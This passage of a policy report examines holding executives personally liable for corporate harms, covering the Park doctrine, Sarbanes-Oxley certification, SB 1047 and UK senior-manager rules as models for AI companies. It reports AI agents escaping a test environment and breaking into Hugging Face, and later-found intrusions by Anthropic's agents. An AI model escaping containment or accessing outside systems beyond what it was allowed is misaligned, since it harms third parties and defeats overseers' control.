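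The trial judge had told the jury that being president did not by itself make Park guilty. But prosecutors read out Acme's by-laws, which gave its chief executive "general and active supervision" of the business, and Park conceded that he was responsible for any result in the company. Prosecutors also had the Philadelphia letter, which gave Park reason to know that his system of delegation was failing, because mostly the same people ran sanitation in both cities. The court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

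Justice Potter Stewart dissented, though he agreed that an officer could be guilty of failing to take proper care. He objected that nobody had explained this standard to the jurors. He wrote that the judge had, in effect, told them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

### Prison for two egg producers

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to the company. Inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. Some of the company's tests on its hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella since 2006, but it tested its eggs only once before July 2010, in 2009.

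The company pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector and to selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour, as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the DeCosters accepted that they had the authority to stop the sales had they known. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He found that they had known their employees were deceiving inspectors, and that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive".

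The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison for a crime that requires no guilty mind. The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Judge Diana Murphy reasoned that the law punishes officers for their own failure to prevent a violation, not for what their subordinates did. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He and the dissenting judge thought that imprisoning an officer solely for a subordinate's act would raise serious constitutional problems. The DeCosters then asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

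Prosecutors who want a prison sentence would therefore be unwise to rely on a job title. In the DeCosters' case, prosecutors could point to four years of warning signs, and they still did not have to prove what the two men knew about the eggs, which would have been the hardest part.

### Why the penalties have to stay modest

Lawyers call offences of this kind public-welfare offences. They protect people from dangers they can't detect or avoid, such as filth in a warehouse that shoppers never see. Frankfurter conceded that convicting someone who didn't know was harsh, but he thought Congress had chosen to put the hardship on people who at least had the opportunity to find out, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless".

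Because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, courts limit how severely the defendant can be punished. Under the test set out by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the penalty must be relatively small, the conviction must not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress must have intended the result. That court has accepted a maximum of one year in prison. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that a felony carrying up to two years was too severe. Similarly, the food and drug statute allows more than a year in prison only if the defendant has a previous conviction or intended to defraud or mislead.

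A misdemeanour conviction can still have serious consequences for an executive. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misbranding the drug. They avoided prison but paid $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from federal health programmes, which in practice excludes a person from much of the industry. An appeal court later told the government to justify the length of the ban.

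Laws that allow long prison sentences for officers generally require proof of fault. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe, a former Australian policy adviser, describes workplace manslaughter laws he worked on. Under these laws, an officer can face up to 25 years in prison, but only when negligence causes a death.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test

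The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must prove more about an individual than a *Park* prosecutor does, but its cases are civil and nobody goes to prison. Kristy Ross was an executive at a company whose internet advertisements tricked people into buying security software. In *FTC v. Ross* (2014), the Fourth Circuit held her liable under the agency's usual test, which requires knowledge and either participation or control. The agency can prove knowledge by showing that the person actually knew, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out.

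Ross argued that the FTC should have to show that she knew of specific deceptive practices and failed to stop them. The court feared that this narrower rule would leave the agency with orders against "the lifeless entity of a corporation" while the people behind the deception escaped (Tushnet, 2014, *FTC successfully imposes individual liability on high-level employee*). In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the power that judges had used to make Ross repay customers, so the FTC now needs another legal basis to collect money.

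The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon and three of its executives in 2023, accusing them of enrolling customers in Prime, Amazon's subscription service, without their consent. A 2010 statute on online sales let the agency seek penalties and refunds. According to Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025), the judge applied the participation-or-control test before trial and found it beyond dispute that two of the executives had direct responsibility for the subscription programme. The case settled on the fourth day of trial. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, while the two executives paid nothing and must obey the settlement order for three years, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The third executive was dismissed from the case.

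In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received demands for testimony, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Each company's document demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

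A demand for testimony is a good way to gather evidence of what an executive knew, the part of the test that outsiders find hardest to prove, though it is not an accusation. A chief executive who approves releases plainly has control. The executive may have to say under oath what they knew about a safeguard's failures while the company was advertising it. The agency would still have to show that the company did something unfair or deceptive. A dangerous model isn't enough for a deception case unless the company misled people about it.

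### Managers under the UK Online Safety Act

The UK gives executives more warning. Its *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates search engines and services on which users share content, so it covers some AI chatbots but not others. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that the Act does not make directors criminally liable for everything their company gets wrong. Managers are mainly at risk of liability in two situations.

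The first is when the company withholds information. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager in its response. If the company fails to comply, the named manager also commits an offence if they didn't take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the failure. This resembles the *Park* rule, but the manager is named in advance and can avoid guilt by taking those steps. Managers are exposed only if the company names them, so a company that ignores the notice altogether puts nobody at risk under this section.

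The second is when the company disobeys an order. If Ofcom finds that a company has broken its duties, it can issue a confirmation decision that tells the company what to fix. Under the section headed *Confirmation decisions*, a company commits a crime if it fails, without reasonable excuse, to carry out certain requirements about children's safety or child sexual abuse material. An officer who agreed to the failure, knowingly ignored it or allowed it through neglect is also guilty and can go to prison for up to two years. The officer's crime is letting the company disobey the order, not the original harm to a child.

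No manager appears to have faced prosecution under either rule. Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act in October 2025, when it fined the company behind the forum 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of Ofcom's enforcement, records an investigation into the operator of Joi.com, an AI companion service. Ofcom closed the investigation without findings once the company had introduced age checks.

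### Spain and France

Other European governments want to hold platform executives responsible more directly. In February 2026 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed making them criminally liable for failing to remove illegal or hateful content. The proposal needs approval from parliament, where his coalition has no majority.

French prosecutors are using existing law to investigate technology executives. In August 2024 police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. Magistrates placed him under formal investigation, a step short of trial, for complicity in running a platform used for illegal transactions by organised groups, an offence that carries up to ten years in prison. They also accused him of refusing to give information to the authorities. In February 2026 prosecutors searched the Paris offices of the social network X and summoned its owner, Elon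 Musk, for a voluntary interview. Their investigation includes sexual deepfakes made with Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Durov has called his arrest misguided, and X has called the investigation into it political.

Unlike a prosecutor relying on *Park*, a French prosecutor has to show that the founder knowingly helped, which is why the sentence can be so much longer. Neither case is known to have reached trial. But magistrates barred Durov from leaving France for more than six months, so a founder can lose the freedom to travel for months before any court decides whether they are guilty.

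### What it would take to apply the doctrine to AI

US prosecutors can already use the doctrine when a company uses AI to make or sell food, drugs or medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Strict liability in the age of AI*, written for executives in those industries, warns that not knowing what an AI system produced is unlikely to be a defence, just as not knowing that their eggs were contaminated was no defence for the DeCosters. If software wrongly clears a contaminated batch for sale, the officer responsible for checking batches could be prosecuted on the same basis as Park.

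Applying the *Park* doctrine to a general chatbot or an AI agent would take new legislation, and the first difficulty is defining the offence. The food and drug statute defines adulterated food, but no statute defines an adulterated model. Canada came closest with a bill that would have made it a crime to make an AI system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then happened. The bill lapsed in January 2025, as CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* recounts. Prosecutors would still have had to prove knowledge or recklessness, which *Park* does not require.

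An offence could instead be skipping a required precaution, such as releasing a model without a mandatory test. It would also need to cover internal use as well as public releases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe, who proposes a new crime for companies that fail to prevent harm by their AI, defines deployment to include internal use for this reason.

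Legislators would also have to choose which products to cover, and Frankfurter's argument about a helpless public fits some much better than others. A child talking to a companion chatbot can't inspect the model's training, but a bank that buys the same model can test it and negotiate a contract. Hugging Face was not a customer in the July incident, so it had no chance to refuse the product. Slabe opposes strict criminal liability for AI partly because AI's benefits are so broad. He argues that discouraging some transport of nuclear waste does society little harm, but that convicting careful AI developers would discourage work that people want.

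The hardest part of the offence to write would be the standard of prevention. People know how to keep rodents out of a warehouse, and the DeCosters had already got rid of salmonella at their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer. If one harmful answer were enough for the offence, either every chief executive in the industry would be guilty or all of them could plead that they were powerless to prevent it.

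In *Park*, the Court was prepared to assume that no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, but it saw no reason why he couldn't keep 16 warehouses clean. Similarly, the chief executive of an AI company can't supervise hundreds of millions of conversations, but can make sure that staff finish the safety tests and that a test environment has no working connection to the internet. A workable law would punish executives for failing to take steps like these, which are within their power.

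Proving authority would be comparatively easy, because the release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic specify who makes the final decision. A prosecutor could read these documents to a jury, as Park's prosecutors did with Acme's by-laws. Frankfurter's phrase "responsible share" could also cover the experts who recommended the release, so a fair statute would name the positions to which it applies.

### Guilt without fault

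Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, objected that "guilt is personal" and that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known about the shipments. If Congress wanted to punish officers for what their companies did, he wrote, it had to say so clearly. In support of the DeCosters, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the Constitution forbids prison for an offence that requires no fault, and the Cato Institute (2015) warned that every executive could reasonably fear prison for acts outside their control.

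Defenders of the doctrine mainly reply that officers choose these jobs and that excusing ignorance would reward it. They can also point to the defence of powerlessness, but that would be little help to a chief executive, who can nearly always be said to have had the power to do something. Judge Gruender's reading, which requires negligence, is a better answer to the objection. Under it, an executive who took reasonable care would not be guilty, and the outcome for the DeCosters would have been the same. It would also be easier to defend for AI than the original doctrine, because companies still disagree about what careful practice is and a jury ought to hear evidence on it.

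AI can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, a difficulty that food companies rarely face. Just Security observes that generative AI's unpredictability arguably shields developers under ordinary criminal law, where courts look for a risk that the defendant knew about and disregarded. The guide contrasts this with a California case, *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals about 30 times. She continued to walk them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder.

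The same reasoning limits how long an AI company can call a type of failure unforeseeable. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions into outside systems that it had not noticed. An executive whose company's agents escape in the same way next year will have had a warning much like Park's Philadelphia letter. But a warning about a competitor's system is weaker evidence than a letter addressed to the executive, and the doctrine would rarely apply to the first company to suffer a new kind of failure.

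### How often prosecutors succeed

Reliable conviction figures for responsible corporate officers are hard to find, and prison is rare enough that courts cite the same few cases. To show that the DeCosters' sentences were not unusual, the Eighth Circuit cited the three months a company president got in 1943, also for selling bad eggs, and the nine months an executive of Synthes got in 2011. Synthes, a medical device maker, had promoted a bone cement for a use the FDA had not approved. Under FDA guidance, which encourages restraint, staff should consider factors such as whether the violation was serious, obvious or part of a pattern before they recommend charging an officer.

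Many of these cases end in guilty pleas, so the conviction rate is a poor measure of how strong the doctrine is at trial. Charging an executive with a misdemeanour probably also helps prosecutors bargain with the company, though outsiders can't measure this. Slabe accepts that criminal offences aimed at companies also rarely lead to convictions, but defends them as a way to change how an industry treats risk.

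In the Tempe self-driving case, where ordinary criminal law applied, the backup driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. CIPPIC notes that because her case ended, the court would not examine what Uber, the company testing the car, had contributed.

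## Did making chief executives sign for their accounts change anything?

In July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to make it harder for executives to plead ignorance. The act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every public company to sign a statement each quarter vouching for the accounts, and they risk prison if they know it is false. In 2024 California legislators tried to apply this approach, which lawyers call executive certification, to AI developers.

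Some kinds of accounting manipulation fell for at least a few years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. No study has shown that the signatures caused the fall, because Congress changed the rules for auditors at the same time. Very few executives have been convicted of signing falsely.

### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code (2010), requires both officers to certify in each annual and quarterly report that:

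1. they have reviewed the report;
2. to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading;
3. to their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition;
4. they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days;
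5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls; and
6. they have disclosed any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation.

Internal controls are procedures that catch errors and theft, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment.

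The phrase "to their knowledge" protects an honest executive whose staff deceived them. It applies to the statements about the accounts but not to those about controls, so an executive who never set up a way to learn about problems can't certify truthfully. In the opening statement, executives certify that they have reviewed the filing, and FindLaw, a legal information site, advises them that this means they have read and understood all of it.

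Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. Both officers certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who signs knowing this is untrue faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. The statute doesn't explain the difference between signing knowingly and signing willfully, but courts generally read "willfully" in criminal statutes to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

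Under Section 304, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief must return any bonus or share-based pay from the 12 months after the faulty report came out, plus any profit from selling company shares in that time. They must do so even if the misconduct was someone else's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, sued Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any part in the company's accounting fraud. In 2011 he agreed to return $2.8 million. As in *Park*, executives are liable because of the post they hold, but under Section 304 they lose pay and don't get a criminal record.

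The signature depends on section 404, which requires management to assess in each annual report whether the company's controls over financial reporting work (U.S. Code, *Management assessment of internal controls*). An outside auditor must then attest to that assessment, although the U.S. Code (2020) exempts smaller companies and many newly listed ones.

### Signatures further down

The chief executive of a company with 50,000 staff can't personally check the ledgers. Section 302 requires internal controls to ensure that information is "made known to such officers by others", but Congress left companies to work out how.

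Many companies use sub-certification. Suppose a manufacturer has 30 subsidiaries. Before each quarterly report, the accountant in charge of each subsidiary signs an internal statement that its figures are right and that they know of no fraud, or lists the exceptions. Division heads read these statements and sign their own for the finance chief. A committee decides which exceptions matter, and then the chief executive and finance chief sign the public certificate.

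Sub-certification reduces the problem of many hands, since an investigator can see who vouched for each figure. It also forces an accountant who has noticed something odd, and would prefer to keep quiet, to either write it down or sign a false statement. But it can protect the people at the top too, because a chief executive with 30 clean statements from subordinates can argue that anyone would have relied on them. The subordinates carry the risk of having signed, though they have much less power to change how the company reports its profits.

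### The founder who signed and was acquitted

Richard Scrushy, who founded the Alabama-based rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Managers had inflated the company's earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years.

The certificates mattered well before Scrushy's trial. According to the SEC's complaint, senior officers worried in mid-2002 about having to certify the accounts that August, and told Scrushy. Weston Smith, then the finance chief, signed anyway. In March 2003 he went to the authorities and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, and a judge later sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

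At Scrushy's trial in 2005, five former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified for the prosecution that he knew about the fraud. His lawyers said the five had hidden it from him and were lying to shorten their own sentences. The jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, held him responsible and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

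Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts but not that he knew they were false, so prosecutors still needed the same kind of evidence as in any fraud case. When they have that evidence they hardly need the certificate, because the Act also created a securities fraud offence that carries up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors convicted Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom for conduct that predated the Act, without relying on its certificates. This overlap probably explains much of why section 906 convictions are so rare. Smith's case suggests that certification puts more pressure on an executive who knows about a fraud and is uneasy about it than on one who denies everything.

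### How investors reacted

On 27 June 2002, a month before Congress passed the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The deadline for 688 of these companies was 14 August. Researchers could therefore look at how each company's share price moved on the day its executives swore.

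They used event studies, which estimate how a share usually moves with the market and treat any remaining movement on the day, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the event.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies and called certification a "non-event". Share prices didn't respond when executives certified, or when the few who couldn't certify missed the deadline. The companies of those few were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble, so the missing signatures didn't surprise investors. Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, quotes Haslem as saying, "It imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit." The study's data bear only on the benefit, since share prices in August 2002 are weak evidence of what the later rules cost.

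Other studies of the same order had different results. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that companies whose executives certified their accounts had positive abnormal returns on average. *Taking the Oath*, by Griffin and Lont, found larger price swings around certification but no average gain.

*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) covers only banks, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. All 40 banks in the sample certified. On the day they did so, their shares rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than expected, which could have been chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2 points, and the other banks' shares also rose that day, perhaps because investors concluded that those banks would sign too. Counting both 31 July and the day each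 bank certified, Hirtle estimated a gain of 0.85 to 1 percentage point per bank. Analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also converged over the next year.

The 31 July result could partly reflect the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush had signed the day before. But Hirtle's comparison group, the next 25 largest banks, showed no significant gain, and those banks would also have to obey the Act but were outside the SEC's order. So investors probably did learn something from the signatures about banks, where they had real doubts, and little about most other companies.

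All of these studies measure whether investors believed the accounts more, not whether the accounts became more honest. They also concern a single sworn statement about reports that companies had mostly already published. An event study of August 2002 can't detect whether executives behave differently when they expect to sign every quarter.

### What happened to the accounts

*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) compares two ways of making profits look better, using 87,217 annual reports from 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005.

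One is to manipulate accruals, which are income and costs that a company books before any cash moves. A manager can, for example, assume that nearly all customers will pay their bills. Researchers can't see the manager's motive, so they estimate how large a company's accruals ought to be and treat the unexplained part as a sign of manipulation. For each industry and year, Cohen and colleagues fitted the equation:

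accruals = a + b × (change in revenue) + c × (property, plant and equipment) + unexplained part

They divided each accounting figure by the company's assets in the previous year so they could compare large and small firms (*a* is a constant divided by the same assets).

Managers can also meet an earnings target by changing the business itself, which researchers call real earnings management. They might cut research, advertising or maintenance just before the year ends. This is legal and harder for an auditor to challenge than adjusting the accounts, but it can cost shareholders more. In a 2005 survey of executives that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% said they would cut such spending to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value.

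Accrual manipulation rose steadily until 2002, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and then fell significantly. Real earnings management declined before the Act and rose after it. The pattern was similar among the companies most likely to have adjusted their figures, those that had only just beaten a target such as last year's profit or the analysts' forecast. Cohen and colleagues concluded that managers had switched to methods harder to detect.

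Later work supports the fall in accrual manipulation better than the switch to real manipulation. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, replicated the original study and confirmed many of its conclusions, but found that both trends depended on some choices in the research design. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the reforms. In the long run, accrual manipulation returned to its old level while real manipulation stayed lower. If that is right, the benefit to the accounts was temporary and the feared switch to real manipulation didn't occur.

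### Signatures, audits and control reports

Even if accrual manipulation did fall, the signatures may not have been the cause, because public companies faced several other changes between 2002 and 2005. Congress created a new regulator for auditors. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, collapsed, which must have frightened its competitors. Newspapers widely covered the arrests of executives. And since accruals tend to reverse, companies that had used them to shift future profits into 2000 and 2001 would have reported lower accruals afterwards under any law.

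Ideally, researchers would compare companies whose executives had to sign with similar companies whose executives didn't. The SEC's order of June 2002 allowed that comparison for only about nine weeks, because at the end of August the SEC extended certification to all public companies. Every before-and-after study of certification therefore lacks a lasting comparison group. This includes the work by Lobo and Zhou that Cohen and colleagues mention, which found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously once executives had to certify.

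Control reports and audits are easier to study because the SEC introduced them in stages. Larger companies had to comply with section 404 from late 2004. The SEC postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, whose managers began reporting on controls only from December 2007 (Congressional Research Service, *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, 2012). It later excused more low-revenue companies from the auditor's attestation, but not from management's own assessment (Federal Register, *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, 2020).

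*Auditor Attestation on Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, compares companies that needed an auditor's attestation with companies that were exempt. Between 2005 and 2011, a larger share of the exempt companies generally had to restate their accounts. Executives at both kinds of company signed the same certificates, so the signatures can't explain the difference. The attestation might explain it, but exempt companies are also smaller and may have weaker accounting departments.

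Another comparison suggests that something other than the signature mattered. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* found that overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk and ran their companies better after the Act, but not at companies that had complied with its requirements before Congress passed it. Section 302 certificates did not exist before the Act, so those companies must have complied early with other requirements, probably those on the make-up and independence of the board.

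The signatures may still have made executives take the control reports more seriously, and an auditor's findings carry more weight with someone who has to sign. The evidence for audits is somewhat stronger, but it comes from comparisons in which executives also signed, so it can't show what audits would achieve without signatures.

### California's attempt to copy the idea

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated developers of very large AI models, defined mainly as those that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The April 2024 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to file an annual certificate of compliance "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous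 capabilities, the results of tests for them, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would be insufficient.

A developer could avoid most of these duties by determining that its model was safe. To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, even allowing for changes others might make after training, and certify the basis for this conclusion under penalty of perjury.

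By 5 June, the California Legislature had added the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate as well. It had also lowered the standard developers had to meet, from excluding the possibility of danger to giving "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to certify. It also proposed requiring an outside auditor's certificate from 2028.

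The perjury clause became the focus of a campaign against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows is false. An executive who sincerely but wrongly believed a model was safe would not have committed perjury. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley is similar in this respect, and it did not send large numbers of finance chiefs to prison.

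Wiener removed the clause anyway. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. Companies would send the state's Attorney General "statements of compliance" instead of "certifications", and existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would cover any lies. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Developers would also no longer have to specify their tests before training, since they might not yet know which ones they would need.

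In the final text, the California Legislature kept the requirement that the chief technology officer or someone more senior sign a statement every year, and within 30 days of a model's first use outside training and evaluation. It also added a requirement, absent from Sarbanes-Oxley, that the officer describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the testing behind the statement and any outside parties they relied on. An investigator could have used that description to find out whether the officer had checked anything, without having to prove what the officer believed. The Legislature also moved annual outside audits forward to 2026.

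Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). His main objection, which had nothing to do with signatures, was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 law, requires companies to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't require an executive to sign for them.

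### A sample certificate for an AI model

Suppose a legislature revived the idea and required the chief executive to sign the following when a company releases a model:

1. I have read the safety report on this model, and the model we released is the one we tested.
2. The report includes the result of every dangerous-capability test that we ran.
3. The report describes every written objection to the release that our safety staff made and that I know of.
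4. We have reported every serious safety incident that I know of, and we have a working system for finding incidents and telling me about them.
5. Our safeguards prevent people from misusing the model.
6. The model cannot give significant help to someone trying to build a biological weapon.
7. We have taken reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

An investigator could check the first statement almost exactly. A model is a set of files, and engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The company would need to record the fingerprint when it tests the model and again at release. The certificate would also have to cover the filters and instructions around the model, which companies change often. A later update would need its own signature.

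An auditor could also check the statement about test results by comparing the report with the logs that automated tests leave. Someone would have to define what counts as a test, since researchers try many things informally and a company could call an embarrassing result an experiment. A complete report could still describe weak tests, a problem that SB 1047's final text partly addressed by requiring developers to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

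The statement about objections would probably do the most to hold a founder accountable. Florida lacks good evidence for its claim that Sam Altman overruled his safety staff. A signed certificate would let a plaintiff compare the founder's account with emails and minutes, and an omission would itself be a false statement. Companies might then discourage staff from putting objections in writing. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the head of safety to sign a separate statement that the chief executive may not edit.

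The incident statement shows why executives should have to sign for more than their own knowledge. Before Anthropic reviewed its tests in the summer of 2026, its chief executive could truthfully have certified that he knew of no intrusions into outside systems, because the company had missed three. The statement therefore also covers the system for finding incidents, just as section 302 covers controls. An auditor could check that system by planting test incidents and seeing whether they reach the chief executive. People would still argue about what counts as an incident. SB 1047 defined it as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", which two honest engineers could apply differently.

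The statement about safeguards is much harder to test. Testers can attack a model and count how often its safeguards fail, but the result depends on their skill, time and tools. A company could get a better score by hiring two testers for a day than by hiring 50 for a month. Testers also can't sample next year's attacks the way an auditor samples last year's transactions, because no list of them exists. As worded, the statement is also false for every model, because no safeguard stops all misuse. An honest version would give the failure rate and the test conditions, but the industry hasn't agreed on what those conditions should be.

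The statement about biological weapons says that a capability is absent, but tests are better at showing that one is present. If testers get dangerous instructions out of a model, the statement is false. If they don't, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have found the right approach. There is also no agreed line for "significant help", and each developer currently draws its own. The California drafts ran into the same difficulty, and drafters weakened the requirement from excluding the possibility of danger to giving assurance and then to taking care.

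Reasonable care is a legal standard that a jury applies after something has gone wrong, so an executive who signs a statement that the company took reasonable care is giving an opinion. A prosecutor could prove the statement false only by showing that the executive didn't believe it, as in Scrushy's case. The company would owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law even if no one signed.

Defenders of a broad certificate can reply that company accounts are full of judgments too. A bank's executives, for example, sign for an estimate of how many borrowers will fail to repay. But banks have detailed accounting rules for these estimates, auditors who know the rules, and years of repayment records to compare with earlier estimates. AI companies have little of this for catastrophic risk, because most of the events they are estimating have never happened.

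Lawmakers could therefore introduce criminal penalties now for executives who knowingly sign false versions of the first four statements. The other three would work better as disclosures, in which the executive gives the company's estimate, the method used and the main reasons the estimate could be wrong. Lawmakers could turn these into certified statements once testers agree on methods.

Who signs also matters. California would have accepted the chief technology officer's signature, which could have left that officer vouching for the chief executive's decision to release a model. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive can't delegate the signature. To cover a founder who keeps control without being chief executive, a law would also have to require a signature from anyone who can overrule the chief executive.

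## What happens when each senior manager has named duties?

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written list of what they are responsible for, whereas an executive who signs under Sarbanes-Oxley vouches for the whole company's accounts. If something on the list goes wrong, regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime began with banks in March 2016.

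The regime makes it much easier to work out whose job something was. But regulators have punished very few people under it, and most of the evidence that it improves conduct comes from the firms and managers it covers. AI rules have so far copied its practice of assigning responsibilities, but not its official approval of managers or its personal penalties.

### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

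A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's view that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere".

A bank hiring a chief operations officer to run its technology, for example, must first make sure that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and must ask the candidate's employers from the past six years for references. It then applies to the regulators, who can refuse. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected a candidate, though firms may have withdrawn some applications because they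 expected a refusal.

The application comes with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the new officer will answer for. Some duties belong to the post, so a chief operations officer always answers for internal operations and technology. Regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities that the bank must assign to its senior managers. These include the bank's culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers.

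The bank combines these statements in a responsibilities map, which describes how it manages and governs itself. Drawing up the map forces the bank to notice any duty that nobody holds, or that two people each think the other holds.

Once in the job, the officer must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules. They may delegate, but must choose suitable people and supervise them. Under the guidance in the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2020), what counts as reasonable depends partly on the size and complexity of the firm. A statutory "duty of responsibility" also lets the regulators punish the officer if they can prove that:

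1. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the officer was responsible for managing the activity in which this happened; and
3. the officer did not take the steps that someone in that post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

When the officer leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to tell the successor what they need to know to do the job, including any unresolved problems. Banks usually do this with a written handover note. The note records what the departing officer knew and makes it hard for the successor to claim ignorance.

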